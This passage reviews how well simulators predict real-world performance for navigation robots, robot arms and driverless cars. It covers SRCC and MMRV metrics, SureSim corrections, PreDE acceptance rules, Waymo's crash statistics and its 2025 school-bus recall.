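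Much of that drop comes from the three programs trained with sliding. With sliding turned off, they scored only 0.32 to 0.36 in the simulated furnished buildings but 0.58 to 0.64 in the real laboratory. They might do as badly in real furnished buildings, in which case the simulator's scores for those buildings would be accurate and the laboratory was easier. Runs in one laboratory cannot show whether this is true, so the SRCC of 0.875 is evidence only about a simulated copy of that room, not about Habitat in general.

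### Simulators for training and simulators for testing

Adding motor noise to Habitat did not make it a better test, but it may have made it better for training. For all three kinds of camera input, the program trained with full noise did better on the real robot than the one trained with half as much. When the input was measured depth, path efficiency was 0.74 with full noise and 0.59 with half. Practice with errors can make a program more robust even if the real robot's errors are slightly different, whereas the same mismatch in a test makes the scores inaccurate.

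In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained navigation programs for four-legged robots with two kinds of simulated movement. The detailed kind calculated the forces on the robot's leg joints 240 times a second. The simple kind had no legs to control and instead moved the whole robot once a second to wherever the command would take it, unless something was in the way. They then tested the programs on a real Spot robot in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each type of training.

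| Training | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed physics, Habitat | 60% | 40% |
| Detailed physics, iGibson (another simulator) | 20% | 67% |
| Simple movement, Habitat | 93% | 100% |
| Simple movement with measured motor noise, Habitat | 80% | 100% |

One reason for the result is that simple simulation runs faster. In one comparison, three days of it gave a program ten times as much practice as seven days of detailed simulation. The programs trained on detailed physics had also adapted to the peculiarities of one simulator and did much worse in another. Spot's manufacturer does not publish its software for moving the robot's legs, so the researchers could not have simulated it accurately.

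Truong and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks a program can carry out with high-level commands such as "move forward". A robot that is learning to walk or handle objects still needs detailed physics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes a related result for controllers that plan using a physical model. They worked better when the model was tuned for good control than when it used the most probable physical values.

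A simulator used for testing has to be accurate about whatever affects the scores, whereas one used for training can have any error that doesn't spoil the resulting program. The simple simulator cannot show Spot tripping, so a tester who used it to estimate falls would get a rate of zero for every program. Detailed physics does not guarantee a good test either. In the table, the two programs trained with it rank in the opposite order in reality from their order in simulation, although 15 runs each are too few to be sure of their real order.

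### Scans made with a phone

Scanning a room has since become easier. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) recorded rooms for 20 to 30 minutes with an iPhone. They turned the recordings into simulated rooms with a commercial app and with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. They then trained existing programs further, inside the copy of the room where the robot would work, to find the place shown in a photograph.

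In a real university lounge, the extra training raised the success rate from 50% to 70% for a program first trained on scans of real homes. For a program first trained on artificial homes, it raised the rate from 10% to 40% or 50%, depending on the type of scan. The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which measures how closely results in simulation match results on the real robot, was between 0.87 and 0.97.

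Those correlations are at least as high as Kadian and colleagues' best, but success rates in simulation and reality still differed widely. After the extra training, the first program succeeded on roughly 90% of simulated runs but failed about three times as often in the real lounge. A buyer could have used the simulation to choose a program but not to estimate how often it would need help.

Chhablani and colleagues also trained two programs from scratch using only copies of the lounge. Both became nearly perfect in simulation, but one succeeded on 50% of real runs and the other on 10%. An appendix to *EmbodiedSplat* attributes such failures to changes in lighting, sensor noise and inaccurate movement. The published correlations seem to leave out these two programs, and including them would have lowered the correlations.

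The real success rates come from running each program ten times in one lounge. Seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%. The appendix lists six programs, and if the correlation of 0.87 is based on those six, its 95% interval is about 0.20 to 0.99. *DREAM* (2026) reports even higher correlations for robot arms, 0.98 and 0.99, from only three programs.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on the physical behaviour of these scans, because a scan can look realistic without being solid. *Towards Physically Executable 3D Gaussian for Embodied Navigation* (Miao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds the physical properties that Gaussian splatting lacks, and *ReaDy-Go* (2026) adds moving obstacles. In *GASE* (2026), simulated collisions were stricter than real ones, so a navigation program did worse in simulation than on the robot, whereas sliding had caused the opposite error.

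### Similar programs and unfamiliar buildings

The SRCC also depends on which programs the researchers compare. *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) tested navigation programs in a real apartment and its simulated copy. Based on the published figures, the correlation is 0.84 for six programs with very different vision systems, whose real success ranged from 10% to 90%, but −0.33 for eight variants of one vision system. With only ten real runs per program, chance could easily reorder the variants. Developers often have to choose between similar versions of a program, and the high correlation is weak evidence that a simulator can help them do so.

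A simulator can also rank similar versions of a program wrongly for a systematic reason. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared four versions of a program that turned camera images directly into movements. In a simulation made from a scan of one home, they succeeded on 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of runs. In the home itself, they succeeded on 0%, 0%, 10% and 30%, respectively. The versions that did best in simulation were those most closely fitted to its images and camera settings.

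Gervet and colleagues then took whichever of these versions had performed best on the real robot and tested it in six real homes, along with two programs that first built a map. They compared the results with scores from a benchmark of 20 different, simulated homes. For the image-based method, they used the highest simulated score of any version.

| Method | Simulated benchmark | Six real homes |
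|---|---|---|
| Images directly to movements | 77% | 23% |
| Map with learned exploration | 81% | 90% |
| Map with exploration by a fixed rule | 78% | 80% |

The three methods' success rates were within four percentage points of each other in simulation but as much as 67 points apart in the real homes. Even for the map-based programs, whose success rates transferred well, the failures had different causes. In simulation they came largely from flaws in the scans, and in reality from depth-sensor errors, which mirrors and television screens could cause. A developer who worked through the simulated failures would have spent much of that time on problems that did not affect the real robot.

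Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, tested one object-finding program on a Spot robot, on a university floor they had not scanned. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%), compared with 53.9% in simulated homes. The simulated rate was about 1.2 times the real one, a difference within the sampling error of 66 trials. The real trials had a harder mix of objects, including small ones that were not in the simulated benchmark. Without those, the real success rate was 52%. But the researchers had adjusted the program after it kept missing obvious objects, such as wheelie bins, in early trials on the robot, so the trials did not test whether the simulated score predicts how an unchanged program performs.

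Success also varied widely by object and starting point. Spot found the fridge in five of six trials but never found the microwave, the projector or the whiteboard marker. Its success rate was 58% from one starting point and 33% from the other. In five trials it entered an off-limits area, and in two more the operator had to stop it from walking into a glass wall. Each of these trials counts as one failure in the success rate, the same as a search that ran out of time.

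## Predicting a robot arm's real success rate from simulated trials

Unlike a navigation robot, which has to avoid touching things, a robot arm has to grip, push and release them. A simulator for arms therefore has to reproduce contact and friction roughly correctly, as well as the camera view. Researchers still want to use simulated trials for arms because real ones are slow.

### The cost of real trials

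Many arms now run general-purpose policies, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the marker in the cup", and output movements. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that the more such a policy can do, the more trials it takes to measure its performance. Each trial occupies a robot and usually a person, who puts the objects back and records the result.

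Most studies report only 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). That is too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a policy succeeds in 15 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

### Matching a real robot station in SIMPLER

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated test stations for two widely used robot arms. They wanted it to rank policies correctly, even if it did not copy the real stations exactly. They therefore concentrated on two differences between the simulated and real stations that could distort the ranking.

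To match the simulated arm's motor response to the real arm's, the researchers first replayed the real arm's recorded commands in the simulator and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the recorded path. They then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to reduce the error. Before this adjustment, the simulated gripper missed a drinks can that the real one had picked up with the same commands.

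The other difference was how the scene looked, so the researchers placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

To measure the remaining ranking mistakes, Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). The correlation coefficient from the previous section can change a lot when policies have similar real success rates, and a simple count of wrong orderings treats a trivial mistake like a serious one. MMRV weights each mistake by the real difference between the two policies:

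MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ Vᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of policies. Vᵢⱼ is the difference between the real success rates of policies i and j if the simulator orders them wrongly, and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the largest Vᵢⱼ for each policy, then averages these values over all policies. In the previous section's example of four invented programs, the simulator swapped W and X, whose real success rates were 40% and 30%. W and X each score 0.10 and the other two score 0, so the MMRV is 0.05. If the real rates had been 40% and 39%, the MMRV would have been 0.005.

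For six policies on the Google Robot, one of the two arms, SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 and an average correlation of 0.924. Developers sometimes choose between policies without a simulator, by comparing how closely each policy's movements match recorded demonstrations. That method did much worse, with an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308.

Making only part of the scene realistic could make simulation worse at ranking policies. In a test of three policies on opening and closing drawers, the ranking error (MMRV) was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 when the researchers matched the background and the drawer but not the arm, and fell to 0.050 when they matched all three. Even then, simulated and real success rates differed by 13.6 percentage points on average.

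SIMPLER also predicted that a policy called Octo-Base would be more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another, RT-1-X. In the simulator, Octo-Base never succeeded when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the corrected versions. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance dropped more than RT-1-X's. This is better evidence than a correlation over familiar conditions, because nobody had tuned the simulator to reproduce the effect of gift paper.

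SIMPLER is limited to rigid objects and fixed cameras, and building a station takes some manual work, especially for objects with moving parts.

### SimFoundry's rankings and success rates

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) automated most of that work. The system takes a video of a table, identifies each object and generates a 3D model of it. A general-purpose AI model then estimates the object's mass and friction, and a physics simulator lets the objects settle so that none overlap. This takes about five minutes per object. For the experiments, a person also spent a few minutes correcting each scene.

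The researchers compared five policies: DreamZero and two versions each of π and GR00T, which are families of general-purpose policies. They tested all five on four easier tasks without further training. They tested only three of the policies on three harder tasks, after training each on 50 real demonstrations per task. Every policy made 25 attempts at each of its tasks in the simulator and 25 on the real arm, for a total of 725 real trials.

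The mean correlation was 0.911 and the mean MMRV was 0.018. The average gaps in this table come from the published success rates.

| Task | Policies | Correlation | MMRV | Average gap between simulated and real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker in cup | 5 | 0.995 | 0.008 | 2 points |
| Serve fruits | 5 | 0.960 | 0.016 | 8 points |
| Clear table | 5 | 0.810 | 0.016 | 10 points |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | 0.907 | 0.016 | 15 points |
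| Throw away trash | 3 | 0.910 | 0.067 | 21 points |
| Store marker | 3 | 0.915 | 0.000 | 39 points |
| Stack dishware | 3 | 0.883 | 0.000 | 47 points |

The simulated trials ranked the policies well on every task, but their success rates were close to the real ones only on the easier tasks. The older π policy stacked the dishes in all 25 real trials but in only 34% of simulated ones. On the harder tasks, no policy did better in simulation than in reality. Ranawaka and colleagues suggest that small errors in a reconstructed scene can put a policy in situations unlike its training data, especially in tasks with several steps.

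The correlations for the harder tasks are also weak evidence because each is based on only three policies. If simulated and real scores were unrelated, three policies would still produce a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.

Starting the simulated trials partway through a task raised the mean correlation on the harder tasks from 0.90 to 0.95. With the drawer already open, for example, the newer π policy stored the marker in 76% of simulated trials instead of 20%, which shows that the simulated drawer was the main obstacle. But the researchers compared shortened simulated trials with complete real ones, so 76% is not a forecast of the real rate, which was 60%.

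All of these policies had trained on data from real robots. Ranawaka and colleagues also trained the newer π policy on simulated data, and for such policies the error can be in the opposite direction.

| Training data | Store marker, simulated | Store marker, real | Throw away trash, simulated | Throw away trash, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 60% | 20% | 48% | 20% |
| Real only | 20% | 60% | 4% | 48% |
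| Both | 60% | 92% | 60% | 96% |

The simulator ranks the first two policies in the wrong order on both tasks by a wide margin. The high correlations in the main experiment therefore apply to policies with similar training, and a developer should not rely on them when comparing a simulator-trained policy with one trained on a real robot. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem with learned simulators, where a new policy may reach unfamiliar situations or exploit an error that earlier policies did not.

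### Testing policies inside a video model

A learned video model can replace the physics simulator. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. The model receives the current images from the robot's four cameras and the movements the policy has chosen, and generates the images that should follow. The policy then chooses new movements based on those images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

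The researchers used a video model to test eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran the same combinations on real robots. They carried out more than 1,600 real trials, including those in later experiments. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

The model also predicted the effects of unfamiliar conditions. The researchers used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and then set up the same scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most and the toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success across the four changes was 0.86.

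The videos also revealed dangerous behaviour that would be hard to test for with real people. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers reproduced both behaviours on a real robot, using props. Such a test can show that a policy is capable of a dangerous action, but ruling out such actions would take much more evidence, because the video model might not generate the circumstances or consequences that matter.

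The model's main weakness was simulating contact with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Physics simulators do not normally make this kind of error, though they may get an object's weight wrong.

Other video models make policies look better than they are. *BridgeV2W* (2026) attributes this to training mostly on expert demonstrations, from which a model learns that small errors usually get corrected. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models often showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Additional training reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Automated judges can also inflate success rates. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the language model scoring the videos sometimes marked a trial as successful when nothing in the scene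 had changed.

A video model can also predict the right success rate while being wrong about how a policy fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, compared how policies failed in seven video models and in conventional simulators. On two-armed tasks, the predicted frequencies of planning and execution failures were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that made a policy much less successful. In 95.2% of these comparisons, the video models understated the drop in success. A developer relying on them would overestimate the range of conditions in which the policy works.

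### Correcting simulated trials with a few real ones

A tester who can afford some real trials can use them to correct a simulator's success rate. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Badithela and colleagues adapted it to robots and called the result SureSim. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

real success rate ≈ average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result)

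The first average comes from many simulated trials, and the second from a smaller set of scenes that the tester runs both in simulation and on the real arm.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 more scenes, it succeeds 36 times in simulation and 30 times in reality, and the two results differ in 8 of them.

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 29 | 7 |
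| Simulated failure | 1 | 13 |

The simulator overstates success by 6 in 50, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%.

The standard error has two parts. The simulated results have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each difference between a real and a simulated result is −1, 0 or 1, and the variance of these differences is 8/50 − 0.12² = 0.1456. The standard error is therefore:

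√(0.21/1,000 + 0.1456/50) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points

The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points. Reaching 5.6 points without the simulator would take about 77 real trials, so the simulated trials have saved about 27 real ones. Running a million simulated trials would lower the standard error only to 5.4 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 differences.

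The simulator's overall bias does not matter here, because the paired trials measure it. But the simulator helps only if the simulated robot succeeds and fails in mostly the same scenes as the real one. If there were 14 disagreements instead of 8, with the same totals of 36 and 30, the standard error would be 7.4 points, and the tester would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator. A high correlation between simulated and real success rates across policies does not guarantee this agreement, because a simulator can rank policies well without predicting which scenes a given policy will fail in.

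Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each from a single photograph and used a library of other 3D models for the additional simulated trials. They measured how well one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, handled other objects. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, SureSim narrowed the confidence interval by 14%. This saved over 25% of the real trials needed to get an interval that narrow from real trials alone.

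For a second policy, SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20% when the objects started in any of four positions. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation between real and simulated results fell from 0.59 to about −0.05, and SureSim no longer reduced the number. The simulator reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but it did not predict which objects the policy would struggle with in the easy ones.

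### When the paired scenes do not represent the field

The standard error of 5.6 points accounts for sampling error alone. It is valid only if the tester drew both the 50 paired scenes and the 1,000 simulated ones at random from the situations the robot will face.

Suppose instead that the 1,000 simulated scenes match the field, where half of the tables are cluttered, but all 50 paired scenes have tidy tables. If the simulator overstates success by 12 points on tidy tables and by 30 on cluttered ones, the correct adjustment is 21 points and the success rate in the field is 49%. The formula still subtracts only 12 points and gives 58%. More simulated trials, or more paired trials on tidy tables, would make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

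The remedy is to reweight the corrections in the same way that the opening section reweights the failure rates, but this requires paired trials on both kinds of table.

Badithela and colleagues could meet the assumption only approximately. They treated their 120 objects as a stand-in for the real-world population. They drew the additional simulated objects from a different collection, after removing those with no counterpart among the real ones. Their confidence intervals therefore apply to objects like these, and a restaurant kitchen might contain many different ones.

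### Accepting, rejecting or deferring a policy

An uncertain estimate can be enough for a decision. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 69%. A buyer who needs a success rate of 40% can accept the policy, and one who needs 75% can reject it. A buyer who needs 60% should run more paired trials before deciding.

*Predict Before You Deploy* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to compressed policies. Developers often store a policy's numbers less precisely to save memory, and sometimes to make the policy run faster. There are many ways to do this, and some ruin the policy. In one comparison, two methods stored each number in three bits, but the policy succeeded in 97% of trials with one and 20% with the other.

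Their method, PreDE, works from recorded camera images and other observations:

1. Give the original and the compressed policy the same recorded observations, and calculate the average difference between the movements they choose.
2. Do this for a few compressed versions whose success rates are already known from complete trials.
3. Set the acceptance limit at the largest difference among the versions that still worked acceptably, and the rejection limit at the smallest difference among those that had clearly become worse.
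4. Accept a new version at or below the first limit, reject it at or above the second, and defer the decision if it falls between them.

The limits have to be set separately for each policy. One policy's success rate fell by 5.4 percentage points, while another's fell by only 0.5 points even though the difference in movement was larger.

Xu and colleagues tested PreDE on 28 new versions of two policies, making their predictions before running complete trials in a simulator. PreDE accepted 13 versions, rejected 8 and deferred 7. All 21 acceptances and rejections matched the simulator results. Six of the eight rejected versions were easy cases because they failed every trial. The acceptances matter more for safety, but 13 correct acceptances are compatible with an error rate as high as 21%, even if they are treated as independent.

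Of the seven deferred versions, three worked acceptably, three had unclear results and one had lost 33 percentage points. A developer should therefore run complete trials on a deferred version rather than treat the deferral as a weak acceptance. These trials are more manageable because the other 21 versions were settled without them.

Xu and colleagues also carried out 450 trials on a real arm. They had no known results to set limits from, so they divided the compressed versions beforehand into groups with small and large differences in movement. Every version with a large difference did significantly worse than the original. The versions with small differences did not do significantly worse, but there were too few trials to rule out a substantial loss. One of these versions moved a cup successfully in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 19 of 20 for the original. The 95% confidence interval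 for that change runs from a loss of 31 percentage points to a gain of 11.

Another limitation is that the recordings may not include situations that only a compressed policy gets into. One heavily compressed version knocked the cup over and then had to respond to a cup lying on its side. An average over many recorded moments can also hide a large error at the instant the gripper closes.

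## Simulation, test miles and rare events in driverless cars

Researchers can measure a robot arm's failure rate in a few dozen trials because arms fail often, but fatal car crashes are so rare that a developer could test for years without seeing one. On American roads, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no higher.

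### How many miles a fatality rate takes

Suppose a fleet drives M miles without a death. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its fatality rate is about 3/M per mile, at 95% confidence. The developer needs that limit to be no higher than the human rate:

3/M = 1.09/100,000,000, so M ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during the test would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

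Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. The 95% margin of error on a count of n deaths is roughly 1.96/√n of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineer on a safety mailing list asked why the calculation assumes only a hundred cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. But a fleet that large would already be in public use, so its record could not justify the decision to release it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

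The calculation also assumes that the same agent drives every mile, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, 275 million miles would take 69 weeks, but Waymo replaced one 2025 release after only about two months of wide use. No release will ever drive far enough on its own, and a developer who counts all releases as one agent is assuming that no update makes the car more dangerous. Miles driven by an old release are good evidence about a new one only where the new one would drive in the same way, and developers use simulation partly to check this.

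### What Waymo tests in simulation

When Waymo's *On The Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2020) appeared, the company's cars had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and over 15 billion in simulation. They were adding about 20 million simulated miles a day. The document describes the process using a left turn at a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, Arizona:

1. Engineers build a virtual copy of the junction from the car's sensor data.
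2. They run each new version of the software through the same turn.
3. They vary the speed of oncoming cars and the timing of the lights, and add pedestrians, motorcycles or joggers.
4. They check the results on a closed course and on public roads.

Engineers also invent scenes that no Waymo car has encountered, and stage rare ones on a test track. By 2020 they had created more than 20,000 simulation scenarios from these staged scenes, including people jumping out of canvas bags at the roadside. In a later scenario, a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd into the car's path (Waymo, 2022).

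These miles cannot go directly into Kalra and Paddock's formula. Engineers choose them because they are difficult, so they are not a sample of ordinary driving, and a thousand variations on one left turn are far from independent. Replaying a recording causes another problem, because a recorded cyclist does not react if the new software brakes earlier than the original car did. To correct this, the simulator has to predict how the cyclist would have reacted, and an error in that prediction can make the software look better or worse than it is.

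Waymo has also used simulation to test whether its software would have avoided fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed 72 from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one human-driven vehicle at a time with a simulated Waymo car. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash. When it replaced the other driver, it prevented 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, as in the original crash. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) cites this work as evidence that the cars reduce deaths and injuries. But reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only the software would have, so they do not predict its overall crash rate.

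Waymo used a similar model after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to the company's statement, quoted by Education Week (2026), the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, while a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. The car's speeds were measured, but the human's speed is a model's estimate and depends on when the comparison begins. A careful driver might already have been driving more slowly outside a school before the child appeared.

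### Waymo's crash record

Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver by September 2026. Waymo calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

Waymo's more detailed figures cover 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. The company breaks down injury crashes by type, regardless of who was at fault.

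| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 139 | 73 | −48% |

In the simulated reconstructions, the software did worst when another vehicle hit it from behind, and on the road its advantage is also smallest in crashes of that kind. This is only a rough check, because the simulated crashes were all fatal and most of the real ones were not. Waymo's record is compared with that of human drivers, not with a rate forecast in simulation, so the simulator's multiplicative error can't be calculated from it.

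The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 73%, instead of 82%.

Waymo could not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The comparison is also with all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. *Written Testimony* by Waymo's safety chief, Peña (2026), cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that made a harder comparison, with human-driven vehicles that had driver-assistance features. The study estimated that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles.

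The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own estimate from about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers judged which of the reported crashes were serious enough that people would normally have told the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. This estimate includes crashes without injuries, so it does not contradict Waymo's 82%.

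The percentage reductions in crashes may not carry over to a new city. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies by a factor of 1.6 across its five areas, while the human rate varies by 3.6. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco.

Waymo has also not passed Kalra and Paddock's test by driving nearly 275 million miles. Those miles span many software releases. The test also requires that nobody die, but Waymo's record groups deaths with serious injuries. Up to March 2026, Waymo had about three crashes in that category, where human drivers would have had about fifty. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%, but even 83% would be a large improvement.

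### Cars that passed stopped school buses

A crash record cannot show dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo listed "Detect and Respond to School Buses" among the skills it tested in 2020, but in 2025 its cars were repeatedly driving past stopped buses.

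Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. The software had long included a feature to stop cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

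Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. On 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation. Media reports prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In the original incident, in Atlanta, a car came out of a side street and turned across the front of a bus, close to students getting off.

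Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while investigating a rise in such incidents. They installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

### Whether the fix worked

On 5 November Waymo told the Austin school district in Texas that updates were in place. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), dated 20 November, the district's lawyers listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one, a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet been updated, because the rollout lasted until 17 November.

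Later violations had no such explanation. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24. A short test could easily miss an occasional fault. If a car wrongly drove on in one of every 500 encounters, it would still have about a 90% chance of completing 50 staged encounters without an error.

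One of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from US accident investigators, describes a car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone would not have found this problem, because the assistant made the mistake.

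In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer, because the period since the update is much longer than the roughly two months the faulty release was in wide use. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. However, that period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation.

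It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at stopping for school buses. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. A fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for its figure.

### Why a foreseeable situation got through

Waymo's recall report does not describe the school-bus tests that the August release passed. NHTSA requested all related tests and simulations in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Peña told the Senate that Waymo releases a software update only after specialists have evaluated it by twelve methods and a safety board has approved it, so the August release presumably went through that review.

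The older feature and the new predictions caused the fault only in combination, so testing each separately might have shown nothing wrong. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would also have missed the fault, because the car often did stop and made the mistake afterwards. If the simulated bus followed a fixed script, it might never have moved in the way that led the software to register the car as blocking the bus. A tester can therefore include school buses and still not cover the sequence of events that produces the fault.

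The staged release did not catch the fault either. Waymo normally gives new software to a few cars first, but the first known incident came after the wide deployment in September. A small group of cars meets few school buses, so it can easily miss a fault that the whole fleet will encounter within days.

### How a developer shows that a simulator is credible

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must come from virtual, track and real-world testing together, according to GlobalAutoRegs'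 *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring the vehicles in service.

A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that the simulator is credible. Earlier UN guidance divides credibility into five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can represent, and what it leaves out
- accuracy: how closely its results match measurements from the track or road
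- correctness: whether its code and data are sound
- usability: whether the people running it have the necessary skills and procedures
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the particular claim the manufacturer wants to make

In practice, a manufacturer would run some of the same scenarios on a track and in simulation and compare the results. If the two sets of stopping distances differ by up to 0.8 metres, a simulated car that stops 0.5 metres short of a pedestrian has not clearly passed, because the real car might have hit the pedestrian. The comparison also applies only to conditions like those on the track.

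Fitness for purpose matters most for a case like the school buses. A simulator can reproduce braking to within a few centimetres while its simulated bus behaves unlike a real one. An assessor who checked only braking would find the simulator accurate, but it would be of little use for testing whether a car stays stopped for a school bus. Even a credible simulator can leave gaps in coverage.

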